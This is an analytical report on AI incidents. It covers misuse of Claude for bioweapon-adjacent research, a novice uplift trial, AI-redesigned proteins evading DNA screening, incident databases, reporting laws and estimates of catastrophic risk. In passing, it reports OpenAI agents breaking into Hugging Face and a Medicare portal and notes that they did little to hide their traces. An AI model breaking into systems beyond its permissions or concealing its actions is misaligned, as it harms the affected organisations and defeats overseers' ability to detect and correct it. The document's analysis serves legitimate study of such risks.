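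Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. These cases are the closest thing to real-world biological misuse. Three involved viruses and two toxins. The scientists were in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models, and they reached Claude through resellers or disguised connections.

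Anthropic banned the accounts, but it could not tell what the research was for. The same experiment can help make either a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists themselves may not know which. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive science. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists using Claude intended harm.

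Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, was less cautious. He told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He may be right about some of them, since one project was meant for a military research institute and one scientist told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. But anyone using Claude from a blocked region has a reason to be secretive, whatever their research is for. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

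Claude's help varied a good deal. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic, which sells the models, estimates that most of the help was clerical. It also estimates that in another case a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design.

These users were already scientists, and some had access to specialised laboratories, so the research would probably have gone ahead without Claude, though more slowly. No harm is known to have followed. The cases are at most hazards under the OECD's definitions, and some may not qualify as hazards.

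### The laboratory trial

Terrorist groups are in a different position from these scientists. A United Nations monitoring team cited by the Tribune says al-Qaida and Islamic State have wanted chemical and biological weapons for years but have struggled with the technical side. The worry is that a chatbot could supply the skills they lack.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet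 without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who marked the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

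After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed without AI, then about 14 would succeed with it, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26. AI might therefore hinder novices slightly, make no difference, or more than double their success rate.

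The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. It is better evidence against a very large effect, such as a chatbot turning most beginners into competent virologists.

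The effect was small partly because the models were often wrong. They frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. These were AI malfunctions in a laboratory, but they count as level 1 because they happened inside a trial. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one.

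The result may not hold for current systems, because many of the mistakes were in the models' advice, and more accurate models could avoid them. The volunteers used mid-2025 systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 becoming available only in the last weeks. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be in a real attempt. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials or avoid attention, and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The trial may therefore underestimate what AI can do now and overestimate how far a beginner would get alone.

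### Capability tests and developers' thresholds

Tests of newer models are easier to run, and their results sound more alarming. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that biosecurity experts obtained detailed advice from several chatbots. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm.

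Relman's test shows that some safeguards were weak, but it is less informative about beginners, because Relman can recognise a good answer and the volunteers in the trial often could not. In more systematic tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a standard design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks current chatbots have a fairly limited effect on biological risk. In a New York Times analysis summarised by enikos.gr, he was more concerned about models trained directly on biological data.

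Companies use such tests to decide how heavily to protect a model. Anthropic and OpenAI each set two main biological thresholds, which OpenAI calls "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the lower threshold if it could give people with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon. The higher threshold concerns new weapons, which Anthropic assesses as a separate threat.

Both companies first treated the lower threshold as reached in 2025, and both described this as a precaution. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, although it had not determined that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, as "High" in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

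The higher threshold, for novel weapons, is now harder to judge. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, stated that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Both can be true only if the threshold requires more than significant help to a well-resourced group, so a model that has not crossed it may still be dangerous.

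Anthropic also says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it cannot say the same of current models. It therefore put stronger safeguards on recent models, notably Fable 5, "out of an abundance of caution". This is a sensible policy if a mistake could be catastrophic. Because the safeguards are precautionary, they do not prove that the models can do what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

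### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs a dangerous protein on a computer still needs DNA to make it, and most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. These companies often check orders against known dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann et al.) calls this step a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical.

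AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its function may survive. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening systems would still detect such proteins. According to heise online, they used freely available AI to produce more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, and thousands passed undetected.

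The researchers then worked with the screening providers to update their systems, which afterwards caught 97% of the variants that seemed most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec. The remaining 3% matters because a determined buyer could submit more than one design. But the variants existed only as computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would have worked.

This was a level 1 failure, and AI was a contributing cause, because the screening software had not been built to recognise redesigned proteins. Encouragingly, researchers found the weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it. But the repair protects only orders placed with companies that use the updated software, and it screens for altered versions of known threats. A scientist commenting for the Science Media Centre said that predicting which entirely new proteins might be dangerous remains a significant challenge. In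 late 2026, the United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew what the journal Science called "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

### Why a biological attack might go unrecognised

People notice immediately when a power station fails, but after a biological release, investigators might have to establish that there had been an attack before they could ask the usual questions about AI's role.

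Delay is one obstacle, because people may fall ill days after exposure, by which time they have travelled and gone to different doctors. In September 1984, as *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants, and about 750 people became ill. Health officials investigated at the time, but it took about a year, and a criminal investigation of the group, to establish that the contamination was deliberate.

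Most outbreaks have natural causes. Anthropic notes that the virus in one of its five cases already circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. An outbreak could also result from a laboratory accident. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former US officials and specialists, concluded that methods for tracing attacks have improved since the anthrax letters of 2001, but that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who was responsible for one.

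Even if investigators caught the attacker, they might find no trace of AI use. Hindustan Times reports that the husband in the North Carolina case says he found a handwritten note that included the instruction "clear all convos". OpenAI could still identify the user and gave information to the police. Investigators would have less evidence if the attacker had used a service that keeps no records, like the resale platform in one of Anthropic's cases, or had run a model on a private computer.

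AI may leave more evidence when it designs an organism than when it gives advice. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify pathogens engineered with AI, although the commission warns that AI could also design agents that evade current attribution methods. If a chatbot only helped someone grow a natural strain, the organism would contain no sign of AI design for such a tool to detect.

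## How incidents are recorded and what goes missing

Ordinary AI failures can disappear before anyone outside the organisation hears of them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route from an event to a public database as a funnel with a series of filters. An event must pass every filter to enter the public record.

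### From the control room to the database

Suppose the invented water company's model lets the pressure drop in one district for an hour every few nights. For that to reach a public database, five things have to happen:

1. **Detection.** Someone has to notice the problem and suspect the model. Alarms don't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Slow or scattered harm often drops out here, and so does any failure that staff blame on a bad sensor.
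2. **Internal report.** An engineer has to write it down. Near misses are easily lost at this point because nothing needs repair. Other high-risk industries collect them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so with AI. The wording can also change, as it did at Amazon when someone removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from an internal document.
3. **Disclosure.** The company has to tell an outsider. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, point out that organisations have little motive to do this unless a law requires it or rewards it. Even a company that does disclose may take its time, as OpenAI did over the Medicare portal.
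4. **Press coverage.** A journalist has to find the story interesting. Mengesha and colleagues think an event is most likely to get through if it is sudden, dramatic, obviously about AI and harmful to someone who speaks English and complains loudly. Weak showers in one district meet none of these conditions. Governments may also suppress incidents related to terrorism for reasons of national security.
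5. **Classification.** An editor or a program has to find the article, decide that it describes harm from AI, and match it with other articles about the same event.

The losses at each step multiply, so if half of all events survived each of the five steps, only one in 32 would reach the database. Nobody knows the real proportions, but they must vary widely. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance in San Francisco will almost certainly reach the database, while a bad forecast in a utility's control room may almost never do so.

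Even prominent events can take a while to be recorded. The AI Incident Database lists the strike on Minab as Incident 1492. According to Atherton, the numbering had only reached 1470 by the end of April, so the database seems to have added the strike at least two months after it happened.

### Four public collections

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new incident.

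The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards is mostly automatic and draws on OECD scans of 150,000 news sources. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a program retrieves events with AI-related tags from a news service, and a language model classifies each one from a summary as an incident, a hazard or neither.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another hand-compiled collection. It covers older automation as well as AI, and includes events that only might have caused harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's records by cause and type of harm, and gathers no events of its own. The AI Incident Database's *scalable ai incident classification*, which describes a similar tool, reports that the tool still misclassifies some incidents.

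| Collection | Source of entries | Who or what classifies them | Unit counted | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers' submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | An incident, with every report about it attached | 1,460 incidents, around May 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Automatic scan of the news | A language model | A news event, labelled as an incident or a hazard | About 17,629 incidents and hazards, September 2026 |
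| AIAAIC | News and public submissions | Human editors | An incident or controversy | More than 1,000; the exact current figure is unclear |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | A language model | The AI Incident Database's incidents | 1,366 incidents, March 2026 |

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has about twelve times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but many of them aren't separate failures. When Mengesha and colleagues counted the entries, more than a third were hazards (5,312 out of 14,530), and many others were duplicates or general articles about a trend.

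None of the four is a good guide to AI failures in power and water. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC mainly record harm to individuals and have limited coverage of failures in critical infrastructure. Atherton's roundup fits this description, since the largest group among its 109 new records was 22 scams, most of them involving fake videos of doctors or celebrities.

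Growth in these totals is also hard to interpret, because it partly reflects where the editor looked. Many of Atherton's new records concern older events, because he had been searching news from south-eastern Europe for cases that the database had missed. For example, a Croatian fake video from 2023 entered the database in 2026.

The OECD tries to correct for the growth in AI news by measuring reports of incidents as a share of that news, and finds that the share has fallen. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes. But the share of AI news about incidents can fall even while failures become more common, if newspapers print more articles on other subjects, such as AI companies' finances.

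### Reports are not incidents

An incident is an event, and a report is an article or other document that describes it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites the MIT tracker's count of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents, so counting each report as a separate incident would overstate the number of incidents about fourfold.

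Counting database entries as incidents can also create a false trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Some duplicates arise because the monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may record a lawsuit filed months after a death as a new event.

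Counting incidents can understate harm, because one entry can cover many harms. One search of the AI Incident Database found only 12 incidents for 2025, but the researchers' program estimated that these involved between about 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these conversations came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and one about chatbot personas on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harm. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, depending on whether the unit is the break-in or the agent. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of unit as an unsolved problem.

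### How the OECD monitor sorted three events

The OECD prints the language model's reasoning next to each label, so outsiders can check it. The model labelled the US Navy's drone-boat accidents, Anduril's test failures and the attacks on Siemens controllers as incidents, meaning harm had already occurred.

The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* gives the drone boat case the right label, based on damage to the vessels, which counts as harm under the OECD's definition. But its reasoning is shaky. It describes the collision as a direct result of an AI malfunction, whereas Reuters' source blamed human error as well, and nobody has shown that a learned model was at fault. The entry also lists physical injury among the harms, although the captain who fell into the water declined medical attention.

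The OECD entry *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* combines drone crashes, stalled boats, a fire and problems in Ukraine. Labelling the entry an "incident" is defensible because the fire burned 22 acres. But the classification model also labelled the entry's 35 articles separately, and those labels were inconsistent, with 27 articles marked as incidents, seven as hazards and one as background information.

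Some of the disagreements concern what appears to be the same article. Yahoo! Finance and ThePrint ran a story about a crashed test drone under the same headline. The model labelled the first copy a hazard because "no direct harm has occurred" and the second an incident because the harm was "realized rather than potential". A human editor might also be unsure whether the crash counts as harm, but would presumably label both copies the same way.

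The label for the Siemens attacks seems wrong. The model-generated explanation in the OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* is that the attacks have "already resulted in harm or disruption". But the advisory by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA reports no damage or disruption. "Hazard" fits better, unless the intrusion itself counts as harm, and the explanation doesn't rely on that. A researcher using the monitor to count AI attacks that had disrupted infrastructure would therefore include this case, although no plant is known to have stopped.

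Of 17 consecutive entries in the monitor from 12 to 14 September 2026, eight are hazards, and all eight are warnings, worries or announcements. They include a speech by China's minister of state security and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could soon take over the internet. Two cover the same call by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow AI development. None describes a near miss, such as a wrong command that an engineer cancelled in time.

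The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes a case in which a Ukrainian naval drone destroyed a Russian one. This fits the OECD's definition, which covers harm from the use of AI, but the drone did what its operators wanted. A count of AI incidents in defence will therefore rise whenever an army uses more AI weapons, even if none malfunctions. The OECD describes the monitor as a beta version and warns readers not to treat its contents as official views.

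### Who has to report a failure

Few laws require organisations to report AI failures, which makes it a bigger problem to rely on a database built from news articles. Many more laws require reports of outages, break-ins and crashes, but those reports don't have to include any information about AI.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Any question about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | Yes |
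| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Yes |
| EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Operators of essential and important services | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | No |
| US cyber reporting law (CIRCIA), once its final rule takes effect | Critical infrastructure companies | 72 hours | No |
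| US Department of Energy's form DOE-417 | Electricity companies | One hour for the gravest events | No |
| US aviation accident rules | Aircraft operators | Immediately | No |

Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the duty to report incidents under Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments passed that year postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The duty therefore started before the rules it depends on. It isn't clear how a regulator could enforce it against the supplier of a water company's model in the meantime, so a steady flow of reports before December 2027 seems unlikely.

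Two days is very little time to find out whether AI caused an outage, given that the cause of the November ground stop was still in dispute weeks later. The Act allows for this by letting a provider send an incomplete report first and a full one afterwards.

An exception in Article 73 creates a larger gap. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to use the AI Act's channel only for breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could divert some reports about power and water into systems that don't record AI's role. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that nobody has to combine or publish the reports that different EU authorities receive.

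The American state laws cover even fewer events. In California, a loss of control over an advanced model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that clause would not have required a report. The clause on models that deceive their developers might have required one, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents' behaviour met its conditions. New York's law borrows California's definition and has the same limits. California's emergency services office must give legislators an anonymised summary each year from 2027, but individual reports stay confidential. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI.

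The older rules probably capture many more failures. If a faulty AI model blacked out a city, the electricity company would have to tell the Department of Energy within hours. But it could describe the cause as an operator's action or an equipment fault, and a researcher who searched the records for AI would not find the incident. Even the advisory about AI-written attacks on Siemens controllers has this gap. Its list of what victims should report includes the time and place, the type of activity, the number of people affected and the equipment involved, but not any sign that the attackers used AI.

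Aviation records incidents better, though its reporting systems also predate learned models. Official investigators in the United States publish their findings on serious accidents. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, in return for some protection from penalties. The industry learns from these reports about near misses that would otherwise go unrecorded.

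Road vehicles are the main exception to the neglect of AI in incident reporting. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues give crash filings as an example of the strongest kind of evidence, because an analyst can read the numbers directly instead of estimating them from the news. But such filings don't measure delay, which was the main harm when Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco's streets during a blackout.

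### Military inquiries

Armed forces often investigate their failures thoroughly, but for their own use. After a serious crash, the US Air Force typically runs two inquiries. A safety board tries to prevent the next accident. It can promise witnesses and contractors that nobody will use their statements to punish or sue them, and its analysis stays within the military. A separate accident board writes a report that the Air Force normally publishes. That board gets the factual evidence, such as flight data and photographs of the wreckage, but not the confidential statements or the safety board's conclusions.

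The secrecy is sensible because a mechanic who fears a court martial may not admit to leaving a bolt loose. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1984, ruling in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* that the Air Force could withhold such statements from freedom of information requests. But the secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to learn why AI systems fail. The person best placed to explain a learned model's failure is often an engineer at the company that built it, who may speak frankly only to the safety board.

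Inquiries into civilian deaths, by contrast, often begin with an allegation from a journalist, a relative or a monitoring group such as Airwars. Military staff compare the allegation with their records of strikes and any video, and decide whether it is more likely than not that civilians died. A commander may then appoint an officer to take statements, establish what went wrong and recommend changes. That officer usually belongs to the same armed forces, and often to the same command, as the people who planned the strike.

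Most of this work never becomes public. In 2021 The New York Times published the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, which it had obtained through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. The military has reasons to keep such files closed, since they may reveal how good its cameras are, name an informant or prejudice a trial, and they are often embarrassing. The unpublished report on Minab could well contain all three kinds of sensitive information, but that may not be the real reason for the delay.

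Governments can choose to release more. Britain published a frank summary of its Tornado inquiry the year after the shootdown. But no public rule appears to require either kind of American inquiry to state whether a learned model was running. A published report could therefore be accurate about a strike and still leave AI's role unknown.

### Separating harm from use

Better reporting would still leave a problem of arithmetic, because three things determine the number of incidents in a database:

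recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events recorded

Suppose learned models run pumps for one million hours in the first year, and newspapers report 100 failures. In the second year, the models run for three million hours and newspapers report 200 failures. A newspaper could truthfully write that reported failures had doubled, even though the rate had fallen by a third, from 100 per million hours to about 67.

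This assumes that newspapers report the same share of failures in both years. If they reported half of them in the first year but only a quarter in the second, because they had lost interest, the true number would have risen from 200 to 800, and the rate would have risen by a third, from 200 per million hours to about 267. If the share had instead grown from a quarter to a half, the true number would have stayed at 400 and the rate would have fallen by two-thirds. The number of reports would be the same in all three cases, so it can't show on its own whether the rate rose or fell.

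Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that estimates harm and use separately. An analyst first specifies who is exposed, how, to what harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and use for two periods and grades the evidence. Direct measurement gets the highest grade, followed by estimates that combine several partial sources, then expert judgement. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the method gives no answer. Mengesha and colleagues count this as a finding because it shows where data are missing.

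In one test case, researchers estimated that American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from about 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put a 58.6% probability on use having grown while harm per use fell, and 31.6% on there being no clear answer.

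The totals are less reliable than the trend. OpenAI's figures on bad responses came from deliberately challenging conversations, so they may exaggerate how often chatbots fail in ordinary ones. The researchers also applied figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, although ChatGPT's share of users was falling. These errors would mostly cancel out in a comparison between years if they stayed the same, but they may not have.

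The method does worse on deliberate attacks. It could not classify cyberattacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI and many of their failures go unreported. It almost certainly couldn't classify AI in power and water either, since nobody has counted the systems in use and too few failures are on public record to compare one year with the next. The data therefore can't support a confident claim that AI is becoming more or less dangerous to the grid.

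### Proposals for better records

Most of the proposals from 2026 try to preserve information earlier in the reporting process. Sidhu and colleagues offer monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template, so that investigators can compare incidents from different companies. They want organisations to keep both technical records, such as an agent's actions and permissions, and organisational ones, such as who approved a change. Without the organisational records, an inquiry might establish that a model sent a bad command but not why nobody was supervising it.

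Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about AI agents, whose failures can unfold over hundreds of steps. The researchers propose recording which tools an agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, how much freedom it had, and which tasks it handed to other agents. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but the researchers warn that this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. OpenAI took about four months to find and disclose some of its agents' break-ins from June, which suggests that the concern is justified.

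Detailed incident records may contain customers' private data, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that attackers could target the reporting system itself. They would have good reason to steal a list of unrepaired weaknesses in water companies. This risk is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, but it doesn't justify withholding the fact that an incident happened.

Agarwal and Nene go further and call for mandatory reporting in critical sectors, with independent auditors to check that organisations comply. Such a system would take years to build and would burden small utilities.

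An easier first step would be to add two questions to the forms that utilities, airlines and victims of cyberattacks already fill in: whether an AI system was running, and whether its output affected what happened. Many of the first answers would be "unknown", and companies would need to correct them as investigations went on. But researchers could then search thousands of outage reports for AI involvement instead of relying on newspapers to mention it. Armed forces could publish answers to the same two questions without releasing any video or naming a source.

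## What the record implies about catastrophic risk

Better reporting forms would take years to produce useful data, and people are already drawing conclusions about catastrophe from incomplete records. Some think the small number of serious malfunctions makes catastrophic risk speculative. Others see the same incidents as early signs of worse ones. Some worry that many small harms will add up to a very large one, and some argue that governments must act before the records are conclusive.

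### Few serious malfunctions so far

The most careful case for calling catastrophic risk speculative comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. People sometimes reduce it to "nothing terrible has happened yet", but it relies less on a count of accidents than on how organisations adopt new technology. Its reasoning has three steps:

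1. An organisation won't let a system make important decisions until the system has done well in less important work.
2. A system that takes its instructions too literally, or lacks common sense, will fail at the less important work, and people will shut it down or redesign it.
3. Dangerous faults will therefore come to light while they can still do only limited damage.

If this is right, a record with many small malfunctions and few serious ones is a sign that the process works.

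Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" in an unusual sense. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true value is zero and more research could tell us. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or miss, and further measurements showed that it would miss. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement we could make now would show that the chance is zero.

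The essay applies the word to catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. It calls the risk of bioweapons "real", and it leaves out military AI because that would need a deeper analysis. People who cite the essay to dismiss worries about targeting software or AI-assisted attacks are therefore claiming much more than it does.

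AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting speculative risks in a separate category and giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, because astronomers responded to a risk that might have been zero by studying it more closely. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research and monitoring, so the practical disagreement is mostly about whether to restrict AI before the results are known.

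The cases give the essay's first step mixed support. Utilities have mostly kept AI in advisory roles, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But Waymo's cars had already done plenty of ordinary driving when a blackout showed that the company had too few remote staff. Good performance in routine work is weak evidence of how a system will perform in conditions that routine work never includes.

OpenAI's agents were a bigger problem for the theory, because they broke into other organisations before their release. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, had stated that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". A year later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies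 would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

They still think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", roughly that trouble becomes visible before it becomes severe. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is true of the cases we know about, but an agent that hid its traces well would be missing from the record. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, though the agent had made no known effort to hide it. The evidence for the hypothesis would be stronger if outside investigators searched a large sample of old logs and found nothing worse than the published cases.

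### What a clean record can rule out

If we generously assume that the record is complete and contains no AI catastrophes, a simple statistical method can estimate how large the risk could still be.

Call one AI system working for one year a deployment-year, and let p be the chance that it causes a catastrophe. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n deployment-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

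(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 deployment-years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk of one is 0.3% per system per year. If the true risk were higher, we would probably have seen at least one catastrophe by now. But 0.3% is high for an event that could kill many thousands of people. At that rate, 1,000 systems running for another year would cause three catastrophes on average. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 per year would take 300,000 deployment-years without a catastrophe.

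We would see the same clean record if the risk were zero, so the record can't show that AI is dangerous, and the bound is not an estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because there is no useful class of similar past events and no precise model to calculate from. That is a fair criticism of people who announce a 10% chance of catastrophe, but it also means that the record is too thin to show that the risk is negligible.

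Even 0.3% is too optimistic, because real deployments aren't independent trials of the same system. Vendors keep replacing their models. If 900 of the 1,000 deployment-years came from models that are no longer in use, only 100 are direct evidence about the current ones, and the bound rises to 3%. The newer models may be safer. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) cites evaluations in which newer models often did better than their predecessors on safety benchmarks. That evidence comes from the benchmarks, though, and the clean deployment record adds little to it.

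Shared faults also weaken the bound. If 1,000 utilities run the same model, and it fails only during a severe solar storm, a year without such a storm adds 1,000 clean deployment-years but no information about the fault. When a storm comes, all 1,000 systems may fail together, which is how a local failure could become a level 5 event. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same weakness in ordinary software, where attackers in the 2000s repeatedly wrote worms for Microsoft Windows because so many computers ran it.

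Some catastrophes might come from interactions among many systems. For these, the right unit of observation is a year of everyone's combined use, and there have been very few such years. Five years without a catastrophe would leave an upper bound of about 45% on the annual probability. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials.) That bound rules out almost no estimate that anyone holds.

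Sceptics can do better than counting clean years. Engineers usually break an accident into steps and measure each one. Suppose a model sends a dangerous command once in 100 deployment-years, the manual override fails one time in 20, and the fault spreads beyond one region one time in 50. If the steps are independent, the chance of the whole sequence is:

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00001

That is one in 100,000 a year, and a company could check each step with drills and small incidents instead of waiting for a disaster. The weakness is again the assumption that the steps fail independently. In San Francisco, one substation fire knocked out traffic lights, caused a surge of requests to Waymo's remote staff, and brought out fire engines that the stalled cars then blocked. If the same cause produces the dangerous command, disables the override and spreads the fault, the chance is one in 100 a year,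 a thousand times higher.

### How much a silent year proves

A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but less severe events often go unnoticed. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as an absence of harm among the basic problems with raw incident counts. How much we can infer from a year with few reported incidents depends on how likely incidents were to become known.

In one possible world, AI causes an average of two serious events a year, while in a safer one it causes 0.1, or one every ten years. If events happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the Poisson formula gives the chance of a year with none as e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. If only a share q of events ever becomes known, known events happen at a rate of λq, and the chance of a year with no known events is e^(−λq).

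| Share of events that become known | Chance of a silent year at 2 events a year | Chance of a silent year at 0.1 events a year | How strongly silence favours the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | e^(−0.4) = 67% | e^(−0.02) = 98% | About 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | e^(−1.8) = 17% | e^(−0.09) = 91% | About 5.5 to 1 |

The last column is the ratio of the two chances, which simplifies to e^(1.9q). Someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely would put about 85% on the safer one after a silent year with good records, but only 59% after one with poor records. About four and a half silent years with poor records would provide as much evidence as one with good records, and by then vendors would have replaced the models several times.

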